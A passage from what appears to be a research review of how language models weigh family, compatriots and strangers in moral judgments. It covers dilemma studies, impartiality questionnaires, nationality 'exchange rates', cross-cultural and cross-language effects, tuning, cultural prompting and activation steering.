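| OpenAI models | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Anthropic models | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
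| Meta models | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek models | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Mistral models and derivatives | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) models | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

People's choices changed most when family members replaced strangers. Every company's models changed their choices most when the prompt stated the benefits explicitly, and their shift for family was about a quarter to three fifths as large as people's. On this measure, the models appear more universalist than people.

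Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than their predecessors, and GPT-5.1 shifted by only 4.7 points for family. Newer open models tended to shift more. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 shifted by 10.7 points on average, close to the human figure, while DeepSeek's older and much smaller model hardly shifted.

The human ranking is uncertain. The 95% interval for the family shift runs from 5 to 19 points, and the one for spelled-out benefits from 4 to 13, so the order could well be different in a larger survey. The participants were mostly young, 86% came from a European cultural background, and the instructions told them to go with their gut feeling. The models' averages also come from 108 dilemmas, while the human averages come from 20. Sauter and Schirmer do compare models and people on the same 20 dilemmas, checking whether a model's shift for family is large where people's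 is large. The correlations run from −0.24 to 0.47, with GPT-5.1 at 0.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.09. With 20 dilemmas, only a correlation above roughly 0.44 is hard to attribute to chance. One of the 22 models exceeds that, which is about what chance alone would produce.

A small shift is also ambiguous. A model scores zero if it always refuses to kill the gang's leader, whoever the hostages are, or if it always kills him, so a score of zero doesn't show whether it values a stranger's life as much as a relative's. Most of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule in the unaltered dilemmas. Their answers barely shifted in cases with an explicit order, such as a command to soldiers to stand down while civilians are in danger, whereas people's answers shifted a great deal. Some of what looks like impartiality may therefore be obedience to rules. Sauter and Schirmer could raise or lower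 the shift in one small model by altering its internal activations.

### Impartiality as a principle

Another approach asks models directly how far they endorse impartial concern. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists developed for people. Five of its nine statements measure support for impartial beneficence, including one that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when one could give it to causes that do a lot of good. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7. A sample of 282 people, mostly with some college education, averaged 3.65, slightly toward disagreement.

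The 15 models dated from 2023 and 2024, and one gave answers too erratic to use. Of the other 14, ten scored significantly higher than people on impartial beneficence. The highest scorers were generally small models, such as Google's Gemma 7B (6.14) and Llama 3 8B (5.49). GPT-4 matched people almost exactly at 3.64, while Claude 3 Opus (3.13) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15), among the most capable models in the group, scored significantly lower. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence. That is true of their sample, but the larger models' scores give little reason to expect the same of the models that replaced them.

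Agreeing with such statements requires no sacrifice and leaves no one worse off. A model that scores 6 might still advise a user to help her sister first. Similarly, the people who endorsed the principle in the studies by Earp and colleagues cared no less about those close to them.

Models' judgments of disloyalty give some evidence of how they weigh family against strangers. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and compared their ratings with those of a representative American sample. The models differed most from people on disloyalty, which they rated less wrong, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further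 from the American average.

This is compatible with the previous result, where larger models were closer to people, because the two questionnaires measure different things. A model can give little weight to loyalty without endorsing the view that everyone must give away their spare money. In one of the loyalty items, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that such cases set loyalty against honesty, which developers deliberately train models to value. If he is right, the lenient ratings partly reflect a preference for honesty. Joking about an employer is also very different from neglecting one's mother, so leniency about the first may not extend to the second.

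### Lives in different countries

People in every country of the 60-country survey could favour a compatriot over a foreigner. A model has no compatriots, but it can still value people from some countries more than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by giving models pairs of outcomes and asking which state of the world they would prefer. An outcome might be that a certain number of people from Japan, who would otherwise die, are saved from terminal illness. From many such choices the researchers estimated how much value a model's answers imply for each outcome. For each country they then fitted a curve to the value of saving N people,

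U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the model is indifferent. If the slope a is the same for Americans and Japanese, setting the two values equal gives

N_American / N_Japanese = e^((b_Japanese − b_American) / a).

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, gives the full order, from most to least valued, as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans, with one Nigerian life worth about 20 American lives. The model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

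GPT-4o's answers are neither universalist nor communal. A universalist would trade lives one for one, and a communal moralist would put their own people first, but GPT-4o, which an American company built, ranked Americans last. Its ranking runs almost exactly from the country with the lowest income per head to the one with the highest. GPT-4o may have been responding to need, or to the way people write about rich and poor countries, but neither is a good reason to value a life less.

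The size of the rates depends heavily on the logarithm in the fitted curve, which gives saving 200 people instead of 100 the same added value as saving two instead of one. Because extra lives add so little value, it takes a great many of them to offset even a modest preference for one nationality. A tenfold rate requires a gap in b of only 2.3 times the slope, a little more than the value of doubling the number of lives three times.

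The wording of the question matters at least as much. The original question leaves out that choosing one group means the other dies, so a model may treat the options as two pieces of good news and pick the more surprising one. A critic reran the experiment with options that stated both who was saved and who died. His estimate for GPT-4o fell from 6.2 American lives for each Japanese life under the original wording to 1.7 under the new wording. The rate between Nigerians and Americans fell from about 12 to 2. The order of the three countries stayed the same.

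The study's first author replied that the team had meant the models to compare pieces of news, and that the rates came much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. Many newer models reason by default, so their rates may also be closer to one. Nobody seems to have published a retest on models from 2026, so it is unknown whether they still rank nationalities.

### How to score a model on the $1,000 question

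None of these studies measures what the universalism score measures. The crime reports and the hostage dilemmas mix concern for people with respect for rules. The impartiality questionnaire doesn't require a choice, and the trade-offs over lives involve nobody close. Dividing $1,000 between a relative and a stranger would avoid these problems, but no published study seems to have given a language model this task.

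Suppose a model gives $700 to the family member and $300 to the stranger. Its universalism score would be 30, below the human average of 37. The logarithmic formula gives altruism weights in the ratio 70 to 30, so the model weights the family member about 2.3 times as heavily as the stranger.

When a model answers the same question many times, its average answer could mislead, just as a country's average can. Researchers would therefore need to report the full distribution of answers and how often the model refused.

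Kim and colleagues' three questions would also work well for splitting money. A model might say that the right split is $500 each, that most people would give family $700, and that it would split the money evenly. Those answers would score 50, 30 and 50. Researchers could check the prediction about most people against the answers people gave in the 60-country survey, which they couldn't do for predictions about reporting crime.

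A score of 50 would be harder to interpret for a model than for a person. A woman who splits the money evenly chooses not to favour a real cousin, but a model has no cousin, and an even split is also the answer least likely to offend. Researchers would learn more by having a user describe her own cousin and ask the model how she should divide the money. They could then vary the relative, the order of the recipients and the wording, as they already do with dilemmas.

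### Disposition or wording

Whether these answers reveal something stable about a model depends on what changes between questions. Repeating the same question usually gives much the same answer. Marraffini and colleagues presented each statement ten times in each of six wordings, and judged 25 of their 30 measurements consistent enough to use. People are not especially consistent either, as the Americans who divided $100 twice showed.

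Marraffini and colleagues found that models' answers differed significantly between wordings that meant the same thing, so they averaged over scales that ran in both directions. Otherwise, a model that tends to pick high numbers would look impartial on one scale and partial on the reverse. Sauter and Schirmer also averaged over phrasings, and nearly all their models still moved towards breaking the rule for family. Letting models reason first made little difference in their study. The family shift fell from 4.7 to 3.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 6.1 to 5.1 for Qwen3 8B.

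Kim and colleagues provide less evidence on repetition, mentioning three runs per prompt in one place and a single run in another. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave no usable answer to 18% of the prompts about what it would do itself.

Changing what the question asks has much larger effects. Switching from "is it right" to "do people" cut the reporting rate by almost half, and stating who dies shrank GPT-4o's national preferences to less than a third of their size. These are different questions, so different answers don't prove that a model lacks a disposition. People also answer differently when a story casts someone as a professor instead of a cousin. But a number from one wording can't represent how much weight a model gives strangers. So far, rewording has changed the size of effects more than their direction.

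These models seem to answer moral questions in impartial terms fairly consistently, probably partly because of their role. An assistant that serves the public is like the professor in the story, whom people expect to treat everyone alike. In that role, favouring "your family" hardly makes sense, and people expect the assistant to say it would report a crime.

For people, researchers could check universalism scores against behaviour such as donations and help for strangers. None of these studies did the same for models, for instance by letting one distribute a relief fund or by reading the advice it gives about family quarrels. Kim and colleagues asked models about a witness in the third person, about people in general and about the model itself, but not about what the user should do. A woman who asks a model whether to report her brother could get an answer based on the model's view of what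 is right, or on what it has learned about how much a brother matters.

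## What models learn from text, from later training and from the language of the prompt

When a user asks a model whether to report her brother, three things may shape the answer. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. They then train it further, on example answers and on people's choices between rival answers, until it acts as an assistant. The language of the user's question may also affect which parts of its training the model draws on. Researchers can rarely vary one of these while holding the other two fixed.

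### Models' estimates of morals in 48 countries

Most of the text that models learn from comes from Western countries or is in English. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, tested whether models know the morals of other societies as well as those of the West by comparing models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest public account of the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. Participants rated statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The researchers asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating each question ten times, and collected 103,680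 answers. They ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro.

To get one error figure per country, they treated its six average scores as a point in space and measured how far the model's point was from the real one:

d = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²),

where *m* is the model's estimate for a foundation and *h* is the human average. If a model puts equality and purity half a point too low and gets the other four right, the distance is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.

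The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality in general, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate the importance of care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated the importance of equality and purity in most countries, especially less Western ones. The gaps between the models' estimates and people's views were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

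To check whether English prompts had caused these errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the same local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The pattern also held in data from 63 countries on the seven cooperative behaviours that Curry and colleagues had looked for in ethnographies.

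These errors concern how much moral values matter to people, not whom people favour. Care and authority count in opposite directions on Enke's index, so a model that overestimates both for Americans can still place them correctly on the scale from communal to universalist. A model that underestimates how much people in other societies value equality would make those societies look somewhat more communal than they are.

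Some of the gap may also come from how people fill in questionnaires. People in some countries choose the top of any scale more readily than people in others, which raises their scores on all six foundations. Text contains little information about this habit, so a model could describe a society's morals fairly accurately and still underestimate its ratings. The participants also answered online, and Dolan notes that they may be more educated and globally connected than their compatriots.

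### Learning about a morality from outsiders

Language models can learn about communal morality mostly from outsiders' descriptions of it. A Moroccan shopkeeper who pays his nephew's school fees probably never writes about it, and if he does, he is unlikely to write in English. The English text about families like his comes largely from anthropologists, journalists, travellers and development experts, who are often explaining something that strikes them as unusual. In 1958, for example, the American political scientist Edward Banfield described a poor village in southern Italy where, he thought, people looked after their immediate families and nobody else. He called this "amoral familism" and blamed it for the village's poverty. A model trained on English text would learn about these villagers mainly from Banfield and people discussing his book, although the villagers themselves would probably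 have described the same conduct as doing their duty.

This could explain why the models that Kim and colleagues tested used loyalty to predict what people do but gave it little weight in judging what is right. Outsiders more often report that people protect their brothers than argue that they should.

Some indirect evidence supports this account. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers on the 48-country study, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, where people can publish more about themselves. These countries are also rich and Western, however. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) compares GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion with survey answers from 63 countries. In the surveys, opinions fall into two groups that vary separately, one about sex and private life and the other about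 violence and dishonesty. GPT-4's estimates fall almost entirely along a single line and nearly match its own ranking of countries from liberal to conservative. GPT-4 seems to have placed each country on a scale familiar from Western politics and inferred its moral opinions from that position.

### Changing the text

Unlike these studies, *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) changed the text a model was trained on. The researchers had 56 models, now old, complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and used a second program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Nearly all the base models wrote more positively about "we" and more negatively about "they".

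The people whose writing language models learn from also favoured "we" over "they". In four large collections of web text that developers use for training, the odds that a sentence was positive were 68% higher if it began with "We are" than if it began with "They are". If half of the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, about 63% of the "We are" sentences would be. Most of the models favoured "we" to about the same extent.

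Hu and colleagues then trained some of the models further on Twitter posts by American Democrats and Republicans. The extra odds of a positive "We are" sentence rose from 86% to 361%, and the extra odds of a negative "They are" sentence rose from 82% to 550%. When they retrained a small model on the same posts without the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences, its bias fell to about its original level or below. This is the best evidence that the mix of text a model is trained on affects how it writes about insiders and outsiders.

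It is weaker evidence about moral concern, because many "We are" sentences on the web come from companies advertising themselves, and a sentence praising "our talented team" doesn't show how its author would divide $1,000.

### Asking in another language

A model that learned Hindi from people who write in Hindi might express their moral views when prompted in Hindi. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, the study compared the models' answers in each language with the judgments of people who speak it. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On dilemmas written and judged by Chinese people, the models agreed with those people's judgments slightly more when prompted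 in English than in Chinese.

A low score in Hindi may only mean that the models are worse at Hindi, and their reasoning in Hindi was also shorter. But the models' explanations give some evidence of a shared outlook across languages. In a closer analysis of one model, Qwen3.5 27B, the most common kind of reasoning was about which action has the best consequences in every language except Hindi, where it was about duty. The values of the people who had judged the dilemmas also did not consistently predict the models' choices, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the moral foundations predicted them.

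Farid and colleagues also tried to trace answers to their sources in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish those data. They searched the data for exact word sequences from the answers. The matches covered only about 3% of the words in the English answers. More than 90% of the matching documents came from a single large web crawl, and 96.4% came from the first stage of training. The researchers conclude that the model generalises from many texts and rarely copies its moral judgments.

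That conclusion is reasonable, but the search can't show which texts shaped a judgment. A model could learn an attitude from many newspaper columns without repeating a phrase from any of them. The web crawl is also much larger than the later training data, so it would supply most of the matches even if the later data had more influence. Farid and colleagues found that Chinese answers mostly matched Chinese documents and Russian answers Russian ones, but a Russian phrase can hardly match documents in other languages, though the idea behind it may have come from English. They acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a document caused an answer.

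Another difficulty is that a change of language usually changes two things at once, the language in which a model reads a dilemma and the language in which it writes out its reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated them. They took 847 cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 Chinese cases that they rewrote in the same form. Nine models judged every case in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Suppose that a model condemns the following shares of the authors:

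| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the case in English | 50% | 42% |
| Reads the case in Chinese | 47% | 40% |

The effect of the reasoning language is 7.5 points, the average of the differences along the rows (8 and 7). The effect of the story's language is 2.5 points, the average of the differences down the columns (3 and 2). The real figures for the Reddit cases were 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story's language, and the Chinese cases gave nearly the same result.

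Li and colleagues found that the language a model reasons in affects its overall rate of condemnation about twice as much as the story's language does. But for most models the two reversed about as many individual verdicts, and on the Chinese cases the story's language reversed clearly more for four of the nine models. Changing the story's language presumably reverses verdicts in both directions, so many of the changes cancel out in the overall rate, while reasoning in Chinese mostly makes models more lenient. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long, so the leniency may partly reflect less deliberation.

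The models' moral priorities changed little between English and Chinese. Li and colleagues estimated how much each moral foundation affected a model's verdicts, and the order of importance stayed nearly the same in all four combinations (an average rank correlation of 0.88). Verdicts on single cases could still differ greatly. When wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test, a model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. The researchers also predicted verdicts better when they split authority into duty to parents and duty to institutions.

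In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) put questions from large values surveys to GPT-4o mini in each country's survey languages, ten times each. The questions ask how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model's answers varied between languages, but they fitted public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between Western countries and the rest of the world was also smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys.

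The pattern depended on the subject. The model condemned bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging almost completely in every language, and more strongly than people do. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers stayed within the range typical of rich Western countries. Vicario and colleagues describe these answers as more restrictive than local opinion outside the West. That is hard to reconcile with the Western range, since people in rich Western countries are generally more permissive on these subjects, so it is uncertain whether the model's answers were too restrictive or too permissive.

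A study of nepotism and corruption comes closest to the choice between family and strangers. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, suspected that people who live with corrupt officials write differently about bribes, and that models pick this up. He had six models rate how acceptable various acts were in nine languages, from Danish, whose speakers mostly live under well-run institutions, to Bengali. Ratings differed more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas when the prompts left the institutional problem vague, but not when they named it outright. However, his planned main test, which compared vague with explicit prompts, was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Differences between languages also did not reliably follow differences in the quality of institutions (a correlation of 0.16, p = 0.21). A link appeared only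 when he excluded Chinese, a choice he made after seeing the data.

Under the vague prompts, ratings varied least across the nine languages for two of the stories about favouring relatives over better-qualified people, with standard deviations of only 0.04 and 0.05 on a five-point scale. Powdthavee suggests that people's intuitions about nepotism are stable across cultures. That fits poorly with Enke's finding that managers in countries with tight ancestral kinship report more jobs going to relatives, though people may favour relatives without approving of it. Later training could equally have taught all six models the same view of nepotism, whatever the language.

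These studies found that a model's judgments shift with the language of the prompt but do not come to match those of the people who speak it. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models gave kinder answers than people did in both English and Chinese, though the size of the gap depended on the language. Training on more languages does not seem to be enough to produce a match either. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), which mostly covers older models, found no convincing evidence that multilingual models captured moral differences between cultures better than single-language ones.

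Even a perfect model could not work out a country's morals from its language. Moroccans and Algerians both write in Arabic, but their universalism scores differ widely.

### From base model to assistant

The best way to isolate the effect of later training is to compare a base model with the tuned version of the same model. Few studies do this for questions about family, loyalty or strangers, partly because a base model continues the text it is given, often without answering the question. Kim and colleagues left base models out of their study of crime reports for this reason.

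Shin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RoleConflictBench*, made such a comparison with 13,914 short stories in which two of a person's roles conflict, for example grandfather and police officer. The model has to choose which role the person should put first. From these choices they estimated a strength π for each of 65 roles, so that the chance of role *i* winning against role *j* is

π_i / (π_i + π_j).

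They then averaged the strengths within five areas of life and scaled them to add up to 100%, so a model with no preference would give each area 20%. Family got 56.9% in the base version of OLMo 2 and 42.9% in the tuned version. If the other four areas split the rest equally, the model would choose a typical family role over a typical role from another area about 84% of the time before tuning and 75% after.

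Tuning therefore made this model favour family less, though it still favoured family strongly. Choosing the police officer over the grandfather is also only loosely related to choosing a stranger over a cousin, although some of the roles that compete with family do serve strangers. GPT-4.1 gave jobs 70% and family only 16%, and its highest-ranked roles included ambulance drivers and lifeguards, but it has no public base version to compare it with. The tuned version of Qwen3 still clearly preferred relatives to non-relatives.

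In the sentence-completion study, Hu and colleagues compared three families of models with tuned versions of the same size. Tuning reduced hostility to "they" but did not significantly reduce warmth towards "we". *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) found strong negativity about out-groups in Chinese base models, which tuning partly reduced. If that pattern is general, tuned models write more politely about outsiders but no less warmly about insiders. Earp and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who endorse impartial beneficence.

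However, tuning does not push every model the same way. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studied stories in which someone's wishes conflict with a local custom, such as a guest in India who wants to start eating before the host. Tuning moved Llama strongly, and Qwen slightly, towards letting people do as they wished, but moved Mistral and DeepSeek towards following the custom. Respecting customs is different from favouring one's family, but these results are a good reason not to assume that tuning always makes models more individualistic or more impartial.

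Comparisons between unrelated models can also mislead. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o matched moral attitudes in different countries much better than older and smaller models, and suggested that size and tuning both help. But they asked GPT-4o for ratings directly and calculated the open models' ratings from word probabilities. Also, one large tuned model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of only 0.04 with the World Values Survey.

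### Who supplies the feedback

Dolan writes that the people who give feedback during later training are often Westerners who enforce their own norms. The best-known public figures don't fit that description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In a voluntary survey, 10 of the 19 respondents (52.6%) described themselves as Southeast Asian and 6 (31.6%) as white. This sample is too small to support firm conclusions about that project, let alone about models developed since.

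The raters' background may also matter less than their instructions. A rater in Manila who believes family comes first may still mark down an answer that says so if the guidelines tell her to prefer neutral advice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) leaves open whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, and points out that outsiders can't check because companies keep the process private.

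Feedback may not be the most influential part of later training. *Value Drifts* (2025), which followed models' stances through each stage, found that the example answers a model is trained to imitate largely set its stances. Further training on widely used sets of human preferences changed them little, unless the researchers deliberately made the preferred and rejected answers differ sharply in their values. The study did not test how models weigh family against strangers, but if the same is true of impartiality, the people who write the example answers have more influence on it than the people who rate the model's answers.

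Nobody can yet say how much of a commercial model's apparent impartiality comes from its training text, its example answers, its raters or the company's written guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released base versions of the models that barely changed their answers when the hostages were family, so outside researchers can't compare those models before and after tuning.

### Does Western text make models universalist?

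The 60-country survey contradicts the claim that Westerners are unusually impartial. The common argument that models are impartial because they learn mostly from Western text depends on this claim. A model that simply reproduced how Americans divide money would give the closer person clearly more than half.

The writers of web text are not typical Westerners, but they don't differ enough to account for an equal split. In the rich West, the survey's gaps by age, sex, education, city life and religion add up to about 7 points between a young, irreligious city woman with a degree and her opposite in every respect. Even if people like her had written the whole web, adding all 7 points to the survey's average of 37 would give 44, which is short of an equal split.

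But if Singer is right about what happens when people justify themselves to outsiders, text could be more impartial than the people who write it. A father who would give his son every advantage may still write that jobs should go to the best candidate. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Loyalty words in English-language books rose throughout the twentieth century, and the text in the web collections that Hu and colleagues examined is more positive about "we" than about "they".

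The argument also treats "Western" as one quality. The answers that Vicario and colleagues collected were close to Western opinion on abortion and divorce, but someone can be permissive about divorce and still believe that family comes first. A model that sorts countries from liberal to conservative is likely to confuse permissiveness with universalism, because universalists lean left in the West, though hardly at all in poorer countries. Such a model would probably rate Nigeria and Zambia, both very religious and socially conservative, as strongly communal, although both are near the top of the survey for universalism. Asking models to predict each country's universalism score would be an easy way to test this.

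To learn where a model's own concern comes from, researchers could adapt the $1,000 question for a base model, for example by having it complete a story in which a woman divides the money between her cousin and a stranger. If the base model split the money evenly, its impartiality would most likely come from the text it was trained on, whereas later training would be the more likely source if the base model favoured the cousin and the tuned version did not.

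## Steering a model toward wider or narrower concern

People can change a model's scope of concern without knowing where it came from. A user can add a sentence to the prompt, a researcher can alter the numbers inside the model as it runs, and a developer can train it further. Any of these may change how much weight the model gives other people in general, or how it divides that weight between close and distant people. Only a change in that division changes the model's scope of concern and its universalism score.

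### Telling a model whom to answer as

The simplest method is cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as a person from a named country. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues tried it on five GPT models and compared the answers with surveys from 107 countries. Without the prompt, the models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt brought the later GPT versions closer to real opinion for 71% to 81% of countries but didn't help for the other 20 to 31.

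Prompting also has mixed results in newer models. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. Prompting cut the total distance from real national scores by 4% for GPT-4.1, 14% for GPT-5 and 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but raised it by 38% for Llama 3.1. (The paper reports different percentages because it divides each change by the distance after prompting.) Across all the models, answers for Iran and France became less accurate. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts, which improved the average further but still failed for some countries.

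The wording of the prompt matters because it changes the model's task. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four recent models for 13 countries. They asked each question in the local language, then either added that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as someone from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. Before any of these changes, GPT-5.4's answers were about 0.34 away from people's on a scale from 0 to 1.

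| Prompt given to GPT-5.4 | How far its answers moved | How much closer they came to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.137 | −0.005 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.166 | 0.007 |
| Answer as someone from there | 0.193 | 0.031 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.261 | 0.073 |

Asking a model to predict how people in a country would answer closed about a fifth of the gap between its answers and theirs. Mentioning that the user came from that country moved the answers more than half as far as prediction did but closed almost none of the gap, so a model can react strongly to a user's nationality without getting much closer to what people there think. Prediction was the best method for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well when predicting and when role-playing a person from the country.

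None of this is direct evidence about universalism. The models improved most on religion and did poorly on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 overestimated how trusting Indians are and underestimated how trusting Chinese people are. Wedgwood and colleagues left out the question about trust in one's family because they considered it unsuitable for a model, so their data can't show whether a prompt changes the gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders.

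A prompt can describe a society in detail instead of only naming a country. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built cultural profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay. Their program searched Google for what characterises each people, and a model turned the most relevant passages into a profile. GPT-3.5 then played economic games as a member of that society, 100 times for each decision. Agents playing the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, kept more for themselves than agents playing the Aché, who share their catch widely. Anthropologists had reported the same contrast among the peoples themselves.

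However, the agents rejected offers more often than real members of these societies do. The profiles came mostly from Western authors, in sources such as Wikipedia and National Geographic. Researchers had also published results of these games for every society except the Yanomami long before GPT-3.5 was trained, so the model may have memorized some of them. Nobody had played the games with the Yanomami, so the agents' answers for them are a real prediction that a field team could check. The profiles changed how generous the model was, but the games could not show whether they changed whom it favoured, because the player divides money with an anonymous partner.

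Earlier experiments had found that LLM agents favour members of their own group even when the group is only a label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that the label had a large effect only when agents could not keep points for themselves. When they could, most of the effect disappeared, and what remained depended on what they had watched their group do. Agents favoured whichever group they had seen their fellow members favour. They also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider when they could keep track of individuals. This looks more like copying a local custom than loyalty, and it suggests that a few visible examples of even-handedness would widen an agent's concern about as easily as examples of favouritism would narrow it.

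Personas can make agents partial where they should be impartial. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found that agents with assigned identities accepted wrong answers much more often from agents like themselves than from agents unlike them. Among other remedies, they propose instructing agents to ignore identity. A developer who gives an agent a community's outlook may therefore need to tell it when to set that outlook aside.

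### Adding a direction while the model runs

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes on as the model reads. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, which cancels out whatever the prompts share. They average the differences over many pairs to get a direction, then add some multiple of it to the activations while the model answers a new question. The model's stored weights don't change, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the direction.

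Sauter and Schirmer did this with their moral dilemmas in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 106 dilemmas they subtracted the activations *h* for the version about strangers from those for the version about family. They gave a pair more weight, *w*, the more the family version had raised the model's willingness to break the rule, and no weight if it had not. The direction is

s = Σ w × (h_family − h_stranger) / Σ w,

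and the steered activations are h + α × s, rescaled to their original length. The strength α ran from −5 to 5. With only two numbers in each list, if the direction were (1, −1) and the current activations (4, 0), steering at α = 2 would give (6, −2), which shrinks to about (3.8, −1.3) after rescaling.

As intended, steering raised the model's willingness to break the rule for family by 1.7 percentage points per unit of α. But when Sauter and Schirmer added the same direction to the versions about strangers, willingness rose by 2.0 points per unit. Their fitted lines give the following estimates, in percentage points relative to the unsteered answers about strangers.

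| Steering strength α | Family | Strangers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −2.7 | −10.5 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 5.8 | −0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

If the steering were applied to every question, the model would favour family over strangers by roughly the same margin whether it was steered toward wider or narrower concern. The two slopes are not statistically distinguishable, so even the small narrowing in the last column may be noise.

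Sauter and Schirmer interpret the result for strangers as a simulated family tie, in which the model responds to anonymous hostages as it would to relatives. That would mean its concern had widened. Another explanation is that the steering direction mostly captures readiness to break rules, since they gave the most weight to pairs in which that readiness rose. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A direction taken from choices between a relative and a stranger, with no rule at stake, would be a better test of the scope of concern.

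They also tried plain instructions, one telling the model to give everyone in the story equal standing regardless of family ties and another telling it that obligations are often deeper towards those close to us. At full strength, steering moved the answers further than either instruction, but it also reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 68.8% to 65.7% at α = −5 and to 67.0% at α = 5.

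### Steering moral foundations and cultural values

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They built a direction for each moral foundation by comparing short scenes that violate it, such as one of cruelty, with scenes of people breaking a convention. The directions existed in the base models, and later training strengthened some and weakened others. Steering along a direction changed the model's score for that foundation on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

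The tuned Llama 3.1 8B was much easier to push towards the universalist foundations than towards the communal ones. For the same push, loyalty moved about a third as much as care, and authority about a sixth as much.

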